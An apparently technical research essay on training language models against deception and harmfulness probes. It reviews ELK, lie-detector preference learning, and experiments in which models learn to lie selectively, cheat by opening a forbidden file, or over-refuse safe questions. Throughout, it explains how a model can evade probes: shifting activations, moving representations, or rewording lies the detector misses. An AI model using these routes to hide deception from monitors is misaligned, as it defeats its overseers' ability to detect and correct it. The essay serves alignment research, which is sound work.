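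A revised version subtracts from each reporter's size the size of the smallest predictor it works with, and adds random padding so that checking the size doesn't help. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the predictor has 100 units of circuitry, 20 of which model people, and that the translator needs 60 units and the simulator 50. A plain penalty on size selects the simulator. Under the revised rule, the translator scores 60 − 100 = −40, because it depends on the whole predictor, and the simulator scores 50 − 20 = 30, because it needs only the part that models people. The rule selects the lower score, which is now the translator's. The simulator can't improve its score by checking extra units of the predictor one by one, because its size and its credit rise together. But if the translator needs more than 130 units, the rule still selects the simulator.

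Hubinger had earlier looked for a different saving, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. Suppose a model has an honest output and an output that predicts people's answers, and training requires the two to agree whenever people understand the situation. This requirement already contains much of the information about how people think, so the model needs fewer additional bits to describe them. The honest model is simpler if this saves more bits than it takes to specify the honest output and the test for when people understand. In the discussion of the proposal, a reader saw no intuitive reason why the saving should be that large, and the reader and Hubinger left the question open.

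### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind the ELK report, invited the public to propose solutions. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total (*ELK prize results*). A proposal could win a prize by overcoming all the counterexamples already published, even if it didn't solve the problem. The organisers then described new counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

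One group of entries relied on continuity. In a series of thefts, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. What happens to the diamond is nearly the same in each theft, so an honest reporter's answers barely change, but a human simulator's answer flips abruptly when the trick stops being visible. This suggests that a convincing false value is harder to compute than a true one partly because it has to follow the limits of what the overseer can detect. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change to the predictor but reverses the meaning.

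Other entrants proposed training reporters for a series of gradually more complex predictors. Honesty may well be the simplest policy for a simple predictor. Each later step then requires only a small update to the honest reporter, whereas switching to a human simulator would require adding a whole model of a person. The Alignment Research Center compares this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes smaller updates than becoming dishonest. But a predictor may develop a second way of predicting the world alongside the first. The honest reporter then needs an entirely new translation for it, and adding a human simulator for that part alone could be a smaller change. The reporter would then be honest about only some of the information in the predictor.

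These counterexamples describe ways training could fail, often in systems unlike any real network. They show that no penalty proposed so far guarantees honesty, but not which reporter ordinary training would produce. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### Where the analogy with probes fails

In ELK, the predictor is fixed and training shapes the reader. When a model is trained against a probe, the overseer supplies the reader and training shapes the model, so several of the ELK arguments become weaker or irrelevant.

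The length of the translator no longer matters much. At a width of 4,096, a linear probe has 4,097 numbers, and the overseer has already found them. If translating a belief takes something far more complicated than a linear probe, the overseer has no accurate linear probe to train against.

Computing the false value also takes less extra work for a model that lies to its overseer than for a reporter that simulates people. The reporter has to compute it from scratch, whereas the lying model has already worked out what to say and only has to copy that value to the direction a belief probe reads. A probe at layer 22 of 80 may read the activation before the model has worked out its lie, which could be an obstacle. But once the model has written the first words of the lie, those words become part of its input, and even the earliest layers can take the false value from them. The model therefore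 does most of the computation in order to lie, with or without a probe.

Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for saving computation. A standard transformer performs about the same number of operations on each token of a given text, whether that text is a lie or an honest answer. Unless developers penalize computation, the layers and parameters that an honest answer frees up matter only if the model needs them for something else.

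Fooling a deception probe takes even less computation. The model needs the probe to read "not deceptive" in every context, so it has nothing to work out. It can add the same vector to every activation, lowering every score until the penalty disappears. This doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so the AUROC stays the same and an overseer could restore the monitor by choosing a new threshold. To disrupt the ranking, the model has to cancel the signal that separates deceptive activations from honest ones.

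The comparison with ELK is strongest when an overseer probes beliefs other than the one the agent lied about. The agent that says its tests passed has a false value ready for that claim, but not for the contents of the error log or for what will happen when a customer runs the program. If twenty probes read related beliefs and the overseer looks for contradictions, the model has to compute twenty mutually consistent false values, whereas an honest model does no more work for twenty probes than for one.

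ELK's central problem can also recur when the overseer fits the probe, because a probe is a very small reporter. If the truth and some other quantity coincide in every training example, the labels can't determine which of the two the probe will read.

### Models that answer falsely and keep the truth

The probes that Jayabahu fitted only on conversations with allies had this problem. The same experiments also show that one activation can hold both a true and a false value.

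Jayabahu trained models to lie selectively by rewarding them according to their audience. They received +1 for telling an ally the truth, −1 for lying to an ally, +1.5 for lying to a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. Each question assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, so the model couldn't succeed by favouring one letter. Gemma-2-9B learned to lie to every rival in the test set in all three training runs. Its answer to a rival was therefore always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe fitted on allies, which had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, had an AUROC of 0.994 for the false answer. The probe fitted on both audiences predicted the true bit perfectly from the same activations.

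The second probe can't have got this result by combining the answer with the audience, because the true bit equals the answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and audience fits that pattern. The activation therefore seems to contain the true bit and the false answer as separate linear features. Jayabahu did not keep the second probe's scores on held-out conversations with allies, which leaves a gap in the evidence. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B gave similar results after reward training, with AUROCs of 0.056 and 0.023 for the first probe and 1.000 for the second.

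These models kept the true bit even though nobody rewarded them for it, which fits the estimate that storing a bit takes little capacity. But the prompt stated the bit, and the probe could read it from layer 4 onwards, so the models may just have carried forward a copy of the input. Adding the second probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations produced truthful answers in at most 2 of 1,000 cases, so although the true value was present, there is little sign that the model was still using it at that point.

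Jayabahu therefore also tested a bit that the model had to infer. For example, a prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, the probe fitted on both audiences was at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, so the model had worked out the bit rather than copied it. The probe also worked on new kinds of question, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. However, when the experiment was repeated, the model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time. Three attempts also failed to train models, using rewards, to lie about an inferred bit only to rivals. These failures are weak evidence, but they are what we would expect if lying selectively is harder when a model first has to work out the truth.

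### Is there a lasting false account?

To keep up a lie over a long conversation, a model also has to track what it has claimed. Two researchers doubted in 2026 that current models do this. They noted that models overstate their work and cheat on tests, but often seem embarrassed when someone points it out and then do it again. A person who was cheating would usually try to cover it up.

Researchers tested whether training a model on falsehoods would make it more generally dishonest. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from 2024, to read 400 blog posts and decide whether each author was male or female. The model was wrong 29% of the time, sometimes after reasoning that pointed to the right answer. The researchers then trained some copies of the model on its correct answers and others on its wrong ones. In another version, they kept the correct reasoning but reversed the final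 answer. They then tested the copies on unrelated questions, including 90 about topics that the Chinese government censors.

Training on true answers and training on false ones changed the model's behaviour in nearly the same way. Four of the trained versions followed the government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether or not their training answers were true. The pattern was the same in Gemma 3 27B.

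In a stricter test, the researchers selected 34 persuasive but false answers about the author's gender. A linear probe on the model's activations before it began to reason identified the gender correctly in 74% of these cases, so the model often had information that contradicted its answer. Only the version trained on these answers followed the government's framing more often, but the training had no effect on a test of lying under pressure.

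The researchers suggest that general deception may require a model to act as an agent, keep private information over time and repeatedly succeed at concealing it. Their experiments don't test this directly. They used one kind of hidden knowledge and short training runs on older models, and they didn't train the models against a probe. A wrong guess about an author also may not count as a lie, even if a probe can find the right answer. But if models lack a lasting private account of what is true and what they have claimed, a model would have to develop one before it could keep false values consistent across many probes and a long conversation, whereas an honest model could answer from the beliefs it already has.

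## When the reward for lying outweighs the cost of evading

Honesty can be the smallest change available to a model and still lose, because training selects for reward and a lie may earn more. Let R_L be the reward for an undetected lie and R_T the reward for an honest answer. Let C_E be the cost of evading the probe and C_H the cost of becoming honest, both in units of reward. Training favours honesty when

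R_L − R_T < C_E − C_H

that is, when the extra reward from an undetected lie is smaller than the extra cost of evading. Arguments about representational cost concern only the right-hand side. They can settle the matter if lying and honesty earn the same, but not if lying pays better.

A larger weight change also can't offset a reward unless the training objective penalizes it. In the small model, moving a belief with twenty uses took a squared change of 22 to the weights, and honesty took 4. Training on reward alone doesn't penalize the difference of 18. If a developer adds a penalty of 0.01 per unit of squared change, the difference lowers the score by 0.18, so an undetected lie that earns an extra 1 still scores higher than honesty. For honesty to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 1/18, or about 0.056, per unit. Obstacles that only slow learning matter in a different way, because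 a training run may end before the model finds the evasion.

Neel Nanda makes a similar comparison in his essay on using model internals in training. He argues that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance, so any intervention creates pressure to get around it. If a model can do well at its task only by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If the model could also do well by behaving as the developer wants, the intervention only has to be hard enough to break that training favours the wanted behaviour instead. Nanda calls this a much lower bar and says that it seemed to work to some extent in an earlier experiment of his. In symbols, C_E has to exceed (R_L − R_T) + C_H, which is the total disadvantage of honesty. The bar is low when that disadvantage is small, and it rises by one unit for each extra unit of reward for lying.

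### An experiment in which undetected lies pay best

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) sets up a case where the reward for lying is positive by design. Its dataset has 65,000 synthetic conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. The prompt gives the assistant some facts, at least one of them awkward, and the deceptive answer contradicts them. In one example, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app's recommendations, and the prompt says that a glitch made the app recommend unsuitable content to children.

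The lie detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, applied to the last token of each answer. It was fitted on 5% of the conversations, which were labelled, and had an AUROC of 0.993. The probe then helped to label the 90% of conversations used for training, and the last 5% were kept for testing. If the probe flagged an answer, a simulated expert who prefers the truth judged it. Otherwise, a simulated cheap labeller who prefers the lie did. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

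These rewards set the odds that the labels would favour the lie in a pair. The chance of choosing an answer with reward R_L over one with reward R_T is

e^(R_L) / (e^(R_L) + e^(R_T))

which is 73% for an undetected lie against the truth. For a detected lie the formula gives 12%. Cundy and Gleave's text has 5%, but a follow-up by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gives 12% for the same rewards.

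Cundy and Gleave then trained the model on the preferred answers to produce a reference model, which they trained further with one of two algorithms. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes the preferred answer in each existing pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It is off-policy, meaning the model learns from text it didn't write during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is on-policy. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, a separate reward model trained on the labels scores them, and the algorithm makes answers that score above their group's average more likely. Cundy and Gleave varied the probe's threshold, which changed the share of lies it caught. They had GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, judge the trained models' answers.

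When the probe detected less than roughly 70 to 75% of lies, models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. One model trained with a detection rate of 57% lied in 93% of 100 test conversations, while another trained with a rate of 95% lied in 8%. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, and one trained with a rate of 82% lied in 15% of conversations. The original Llama model lied about 22% of the time, often when the prompt said that outsiders had compromised the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

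### Lying pays only if the probe misses most of the lies

Suppose a model lies in every answer and makes no effort to avoid the probe. If the probe catches a share t of its lies, the average reward is

−1 × t + 2 × (1 − t) = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns 1, so lying indiscriminately earns more only if t is below 1/3. The labels rank the lie higher in 73% of pairs where it is undetected and 12% where it is detected, so lies win most comparisons only if t is below about 0.38, which is nearly the same threshold.

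| Detection rate on the dataset's lies | Reward for lying indiscriminately | Undetected lies among 58,500 training pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.00 | 39,000 |
| 57% | 0.29 | 25,000 |
| 70% | −0.10 | 17,600 |
| 80% | −0.40 | 11,700 |
| 95% | −0.85 | 2,900 |
| 99% | −0.97 | 600 |

GRPO models kept lying up to a detection rate of about 70%, where indiscriminate lying has a negative average reward. They must therefore have told different lies from those in the dataset. If the probe misses a share m of a model's own lies, the average reward for lying is 3m − 1, which beats honesty once m exceeds 2/3. At a detection rate of 70%, the probe misses 30% of ordinary lies, so a model has to more than double that share for lying to beat honesty. Cundy and Gleave found that their trained models evaded the training probe with very high probability, well above two-thirds.

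The detection rate on a fixed set of lies is thus a poor guide to the reward available to a model that can choose among lies. The probe may miss some kinds almost entirely, even before any training against it. Hollinsworth and colleagues had Llama models write their own deceptive answers, usually by instructing them to deceive, but 271 of the 2,979 lies from the 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from the 70-billion one came without any such instruction. The probe ranked the instructed lies above truthful answers almost perfectly, but it flagged only 9% of the uninstructed lies from the smaller model and 2% from the larger. By the formula above, a model that told only lies of this kind would receive a reward of 1.73 at the first detection rate or 1.94 at the second. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that the probe is broken, because the lies were subtle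 and some revealed the awkward fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did. Training would still reward these subtle lies whenever the probe missed them.

The models also seem to have evaded the probe only as far as training rewarded them for it. In the run with a detection rate of 57%, almost all the answers scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored well above honest ones. An overseer could still have caught many of them by lowering the threshold, though this would have caused more false alarms. The labels depended only on which side of the threshold an answer fell, so the model had little incentive to lower its score further.

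This setup saves expert labour. Cundy and Gleave work through a case in which a tenth of answers are lies and the developer fits the probe with 300 examples of lies. To find those examples and review the flagged answers, experts label 18,000 of 120,000 answers. If they checked the same number at random, they would catch 15% of lies, and the average reward for lying would be 2 − 0.45 = 1.55. With a probe that catches 80% of lies, it would be −0.4, provided that the model doesn't learn to evade the probe.

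False alarms weaken the incentive for honesty if flagged truthful answers are penalised. Suppose no expert reviews the flagged answers, so a flagged truthful answer earns −1, just as a flagged lie does. If the probe flags a share f of truthful answers, honesty earns 1 − 2f, and indiscriminate lying beats it when t is below (1 + 2f)/3. That threshold rises from 1/3 with no false alarms to 2/3 when f = 0.5. In preliminary runs, Cundy and Gleave saw lying increase again at detection rates above 90%, where false alarms became common. Hollinsworth and colleagues could not reproduce the increase, even with a probe that caught 99% of lies and flagged about half of truthful answers. At those rates honesty earns 0 and indiscriminate lying earns −0.97, so the model still has an incentive to be honest unless it learns which lies the probe misses.

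### Exploration and what the reward model can learn

Both algorithms learned from the same labels, so the gap between them must come from how they use those labels. In GRPO, the model generates eight answers to the same question, and the reward model scores each one. If one is a lie that the reward model treats as undetected, it gets the highest score in the group, and training makes similar answers more likely. In DPO, the model trains on one truthful and one deceptive answer per question, with no information about how a different lie would have done. It can learn that labellers prefer lies more often when the probe is weak, but it has trouble learning which lies the probe misses.

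The data fit this explanation. If a model lied as often as the labels favour lies, it would lie in 0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t of its answers, where t is the detection rate. This fraction falls steadily as t rises, and is 23% when t is 82%. The DPO run at that detection rate lied 15% of the time, and DPO models generally stayed much closer to this gradual trend than GRPO models, whose rate of lying jumped. In terms of the inequality, an undetected lie had the same value under both methods but was much harder to find with DPO.

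Exploration helps only if the reward model can distinguish the lies the probe would miss from those it would catch. Cundy stresses in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the probe is not part of the reward function and affects the trained model only through the preference data. The reward model therefore has to learn from examples which lies the probe misses, and a high detection rate leaves few examples of missed lies. In the table, their number falls from about 17,600 at a detection rate of 70% to 600 at 99%.

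To measure this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model on the true rewards instead of the noisy preferences. It almost always recognised truthful answers, but its ability to recognise undetected lies depended on the detection rate. It identified about 70% of them when the probe caught 60% of lies, about 55% when it caught 70%, about 35% when it caught 88%, and almost none when it caught nearly all. This stronger reward model also made evasion pay for longer. By their estimate, GRPO switched to honesty above a detection rate of about 75% with it, compared with about 60% with the ordinary one. (Elsewhere they put the ordinary switch nearer 70%, so the size of this difference is uncertain.)

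Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy fully explains the switch. Between detection rates of 88% and 70%, its success at recognising undetected lies rose by little more than half, but the share of deceptive answers rose from about 25% to about 90%. The scoring rule might partly explain why a small change had such a large effect. The second reward model scores an answer by averaging the possible rewards, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. If it gives a lie a probability r of being undetected, the score is 3r − 1, which exceeds the score for the truth only if r is above 2/3. A modest gain in confidence can therefore make many lies score higher than the truth at once, and GRPO then reinforces them repeatedly. This explanation is inferred from the scoring rule, and Cundy and Gleave did not test it.

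A high detection rate therefore favours honesty in two ways. It makes ordinary lies earn less reward than honesty, and it gives the reward model few examples of undetected lies to learn from. The second effect depends on how many examples the reward model needs. Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to need fewer, which could make evasion learnable at detection rates that were safe in these runs.

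### How a KL penalty prices evasion

GRPO's objective also includes a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. With a coefficient β, training maximises

average reward − β × KL

where KL is the divergence from the reference model, in units called nats. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, β sets how much reward it takes to justify moving a given distance. Cundy and Gleave's default was 0.1. An undetected lie earns 1 more than the truth, so it is worth up to 1/0.1 = 10 nats of divergence.

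Suppose the reference model gives an undetected lie with probability p and is otherwise honest. A model that gives only such lies, in the same proportions, has a divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference. At 10 nats, p is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so a model can stay within 10 nats while giving only answers that the reference model would almost never give. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves the general result, which is that the best possible model gives each answer its reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward makes an answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the alternative.

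| How often the reference model gives an undetected lie | Divergence if the model always gives one | Cost at β = 0.1 | Cost at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 nats | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 0.69 | 3.45 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 nats | 1.15 | 5.76 |

Switching to lying is worthwhile when the penalty for it is below about 1. At β = 0.1, the penalty is low enough for lies the reference model tells once in a thousand answers, but at β = 0.5 it is too high even for lies the model tells once in ten.

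The conversion to 10 nats is only illustrative. GRPO normalises scores within each group of eight answers, so a gain of 1 in the assigned reward may not count as 1 in the update. The scores also come from a reward model trained on noisy comparisons, and they may not keep the original spacing of 2, 1 and −1. The formula describes the best possible model, and training may end far from it.

The experiments show the expected pattern when the probe is weak. At a detection rate of about 68%, models trained with coefficients below 0.05 told undetected lies in about 90% of their answers. Cundy and Gleave say in their summary that lying fell from a peak of 95% to as little as 25% as they raised the coefficient to 0.5. Very low coefficients also made the text less varied and fluent. At a detection rate of about 91%, the coefficient mattered much less, and it made no significant difference to DPO.

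The KL penalty can't easily explain why GRPO models became honest at high detection rates. Raising the detection rate from 70% to 95% cuts the share of undetected lies from 30% to 5%, a factor of six. If the reference model's undetected lies become rarer by the same factor, the divergence needed to tell only undetected lies rises by ln 6, or 1.8 nats. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.18 to the penalty, which is small compared with the reward gain of 1. More likely, the reward model did not learn to recognise undetected lies, which is also how Cundy and Gleave interpret their result at 91%.

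A KL penalty favours honesty only to the extent that the reference model is honest. Cundy and Gleave found that their reference models did not lie at a substantial rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a stricter judge, which counted misleading omissions. They found that a reference model for a detection rate of 70% lied in 47% of its answers, compared with 30% for the original Llama model and 74% for the model after reinforcement learning. In 12 of 14 sets of experiments, they could not distinguish the influence of the reference model's lying on the final model from that of the reward model's preference for undetected lies. These are correlations, and some of the sets are small, but they are consistent with how the penalty works, because undetected lies incur a smaller KL penalty when the reference model already tells them.

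The follow-up also suggests that the switch near 70% depends on the training setup. Hollinsworth and colleagues adjusted the coefficient during training to keep the divergence at about 0.15 and trained the reward model for two passes over the data instead of four. Lying then increased more gradually as the detection rate fell. High detection rates still led to mostly honest models, including models much larger than those in the original study.

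### The price of changing text

In these experiments, C_E is the cost of finding different words. The probe read the original model's activations and scored answers that existed before reinforcement learning began, so the trained model could not change a label by changing its own activations. It could increase its reward by lying only if it wrote lies that the reward model treated as undetected, so it had to evade through wording. The probe was vulnerable to rewording. Cundy and Gleave lowered its score for a lie from above 0.999 to 0.07 by rewording the lie by hand.

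How hard it is for a model to reword its answers tells us little about how hard it is to move a belief, encode it nonlinearly or keep a second copy. The KL penalty applies only to rewording, which needs no new decoder. Hollinsworth and colleagues consider it an advantage of the method that it uses the probe only for labelling, which makes a model less likely to learn to disguise its activations. Reward training can leave a belief readable even when honesty breaks down. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies how reward training teaches models to bluff, reports AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 for an unchanged probe in ten runs where honesty collapsed.

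Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted new probes to the activations of the trained models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, instead of the original models' activations. They used the same kind of labelled examples as before. At every detection rate, the rate of undetected lying stayed the same within the margin of error, so this kind of probe missed the lies about as often with either model's activations. This doesn't show that no linear probe could detect them, because the new probes were trained on the dataset's lies and not on the evasive lies that the trained models had come to produce.

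If a developer instead applies the probe to the activations of the model in training, the model may be able to evade it by changing its representations as well as its wording. C_E is then the cost of the lowest-cost method that training can find. The extra option can't raise C_E, but it might not lower it either. If rewording already costs less than the reward for an undetected lie, the model doesn't need to hide its beliefs, and the cost of hiding them does nothing to keep it honest.

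## What happened when probes were used to train language models

In most published experiments that trained a language model against a probe, the unwanted behaviour became rarer. The original probe usually kept working when training used its score only as a reward, but often stopped working when training sent gradients through it. New linear probes could still detect the property afterwards.

### A number game with a forbidden file

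Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, to play a number game. The model reads some numbers from a file and combines them with arithmetic to reach a target. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids opening it. A correct answer on attempt n earns 0.8 + 0.2/n, so a correct first attempt earns 1 and a correct fifth attempt earns 0.84. The model can earn the maximum in two ways, by opening the forbidden file or by noticing that the target is always the lowest number in the range.

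Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to cheat. Within ten updates, the share of games in which it opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100%, and honest solutions fell to zero. Cheating and solving the game honestly earned the same reward, so training probably favored cheating because the model already opened the file in some games and had not yet learned the pattern.

Fel and colleagues then subtracted a probe's score from the reward. The probe uses activations at layer 19 to detect forbidden tool calls, and each game's score is the probe's highest value at any token, relative to the other games in a group of 32. In the first version, the score came from the trained model's own activations and served only as a reward. The second version also sent gradients through the score, and the third took the score from a separate frozen model run on the text. All three nearly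 eliminated cheating within about ten updates, and the rate of honest solutions reached 96–98%. Penalising a random direction had no effect, and discarding the games in which the model cheated worked in only one of three runs.

The trained models read a fixed set of games that the untrained model had played, and the original probe was scored on balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden calls and its accuracy on permitted ones. Guessing gives 0.5. When training used gradients through the probe, the probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.57 by update 150. In the other versions it was still 0.87 to 0.90. A refitted linear probe scored 0.97 to 0.98 in every case. These scores are averages over three runs.

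Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, so part of the fall to 0.57 may come from a shift in all the scores, which a new threshold would correct. But the probe's direction also changed when it was refitted. The new direction had an average cosine of 0.53 with the original, an angle of about 58 degrees, compared with 41 to 49 degrees in the other versions.

The same training run made the model stop cheating and the probe stop working. A probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the model is evading it. Gradients through the probe change the activations as well as the behaviour, and they can continue after the behaviour has improved. Here the penalty compared each game with others in its group, so it could keep changing the activations after cheating had ended, as long as the games in a group earned different rewards.

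The improvement also carried over to chess puzzles, where another forbidden file contained the best move. The untrained model opened that file in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly. After ordinary training on the number game, it opened the file in 99%. After any version of the training that used a probe, it opened the file in at most 0.4% and solved between 48% and 71% honestly. Opening a file can be observed directly, so these figures don't depend on whether a probe still works.

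### Harmful answers

Fel and colleagues also repeated the harmfulness experiments from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They used Mistral-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. The models had no task to solve, so the training signal consisted only of the probe's score and a KL penalty that preserved the model's ordinary answers. A judge model rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, and both models started at about 0.7.

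When gradients passed through a fixed probe, harmfulness fell only to between 0.53 and 0.62 in 50 updates. When training refitted the probe after every update, harmfulness fell to between 0.05 and 0.07, but by then the models answered only 36% to 52% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 with or without refitting. New linear probes reached 0.84 to 0.86.

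This comparison is the most direct evidence so far about which changes are easier for a model to learn. With a fixed probe, the models could lower the penalty by moving the representation, and they mostly kept giving harmful answers. Libon and colleagues had seen the same thing, with the penalty reaching zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40. With a refitted probe, moving the representation helped only briefly, and the models changed their answers. Nonlinear probes had only a small advantage (0.02 to 0.04), which indicates that the models did not noticeably switch to a nonlinear code. In these runs, moving the representation was easier than changing behaviour, which was easier than learning a nonlinear code.

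This order may differ for a belief with many uses. Neither starting model reliably refused harmful requests, so perhaps few of their later components used the harmfulness signal. In the small model, that would make k low and the signal easy to move. The results also come from one run per setting.

When the same probe was used only as a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. The most effective reward used the difference between average activations on harmful and safe answers, measured in a frozen copy of the starting model. Among checkpoints that kept at least 95% of their general ability and answered at least 80% of the safe questions, this reward lowered harmfulness to 0.01 in both models, while training through the probe lowered it only to 0.16 and 0.19. However, the models trained with this reward refused 14–20% of the safe questions, compared with 2–10% for those trained through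 the probe.

To isolate the effect of the gradient, Fel and colleagues started from a run whose penalty came entirely from the frozen copy and added a penalty on the trained model's own activations. The added penalty lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

The penalty used a probe at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient passes through all the earlier layers. An overseer's spare probe at another layer might therefore fail too. After 400 updates, the original probe on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.30, so it tended to score harmful answers below safe ones, but refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87.

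Longer training also showed that the penalty can fall without the model becoming honest or finding a new encoding. Fel and colleagues excluded any token from training if its activation was more than twice the typical size. Gradient updates made activations grow until some tokens passed this limit and the penalty no longer applied to them. The measured penalty could then be low partly because it covered fewer tokens.

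### What a frozen reader prevents

With a frozen reader, the trained model can't lower the score by changing its own activations, but it can still lower it by changing the text it writes. Fel and colleagues kept the frozen reader and trained Mistral for 400 more updates and Llama for 1,000. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01, and the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.86 on Llama. But the answers to harmful requests had turned into long moralising speeches or strings of refusals that ran to the 256-token limit, and Mistral answered only 40% of the safe questions and Llama only 58%.

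A model's activations can still shift when it is trained with a frozen probe. In Mistral, the direction between average harmful and average safe activations rotated by about 50 degrees during the first 50 updates, but the original probe's AUROC remained 0.84.

### How a direction can rotate while the probe keeps working

The direction that rotated is Δ, the difference between the average activations on harmful and safe answers, but the probe uses a different direction. The best linear detector, in the least-squares sense, has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction. This detector gives little weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. Δ can therefore gain a large component in a direction that the probe ignores, leaving the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and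 safe answers unchanged.

Suppose the layer in the small model wrote the belief as a b u before training, with u equal to the probe's direction v, and writes it as a b (u + 1.2u′) after training, where u′ is perpendicular to v. The belief's direction has rotated by 50 degrees, but the belief still contributes exactly a b to the probe's score. The AUROC is therefore unchanged if the noise along v is the same as before.

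Undirected changes to the weights are likely to have this kind of effect, because a random direction in a wide layer is almost at right angles to any given probe. Gradients through the probe instead push activations along the probe's direction, v, which removes the part of the signal that the probe measures.

The small model gives a rough idea of how different the two cases are. If a signal of constant strength simply turned away from an aligned probe, an AUROC of 0.87 would fall to 0.77 after 50 degrees and to 0.70 after 62 degrees, the largest rotation that training through the probe produced in Mistral. The measured values were 0.84 with the frozen reader and roughly 0.6 with gradients. The probe therefore lost less than the angle suggests in one case and more in the other, so an overseer can't tell from the angle alone whether a monitor still works. (The predicted values are calculated,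 not measured.)

### Sycophancy learned from preference data

Fel and colleagues used a different kind of penalty on OLMo 3 7B, an open model that becomes more sycophantic during preference training. They measured sycophancy as how often the model changes its answer to a factual question after the user objects. Each of the roughly 125,000 training pairs contrasts an answer from a large model with one from a small model. A judge model found signs of sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the pairs, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely reduced the sycophancy.

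The penalty targeted the model's reliance on a sycophancy direction, which was updated every ten training steps. It multiplied the amount of the activation along that direction by how strongly the direction affected the model's preference for one answer over the other. Sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept its gains on other benchmarks. The original direction's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a refitted linear probe was perfect throughout. These results come from a single run.

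Fel and colleagues then copied layers from the penalised model into one that had gone through ordinary preference training. Copying five consecutive layers out of 32 transferred up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, while no single layer transferred more than about 20%. One reason to expect evasion was that bad behaviour depends on circuits throughout a large model and is therefore slow to change. This result weakens that reason, because in this case most of the change fitted into a few layers just below where the penalty was applied.

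### Honesty under pressure

Libon and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the original question, using the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They fitted deception probes to honest and dishonest answers from the instructed-deception part of Liars' Bench, a public benchmark for testing lie detectors. They then trained the model with gradients sent through probes on layers 20 to 35, and updated the probes after every step. They tested the trained model on MASK, a benchmark that establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else.

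The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe per layer, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The test used 100 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 0.05. The ranking of the three methods is therefore uncertain, but all of them scored higher than the starting model. A linear probe refitted after training had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before. The answers stayed coherent, with the model challenging false premises or revealing information it had previously concealed, whereas training against harmfulness had often produced broken text.

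### Rewards and labels that leave the activations alone

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reduce factual errors by Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. A larger model with access to web search labelled claims as supported or false, and the researchers fitted probes to imitate those labels. When a probe flags a claim, the model can maintain, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores form part of the reward in reinforcement learning. All the reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original model.

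The trained model produced 58% fewer false claims, but much of this reduction came from continuing to use the probes after training. Of the 58 percentage points, 10 came from the model becoming less likely to make false claims on its own, 35 from putting corrections into the text, which made later claims less likely to build on an error, and 13 from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and corrections but no training, the original model produced about 31% fewer false claims.

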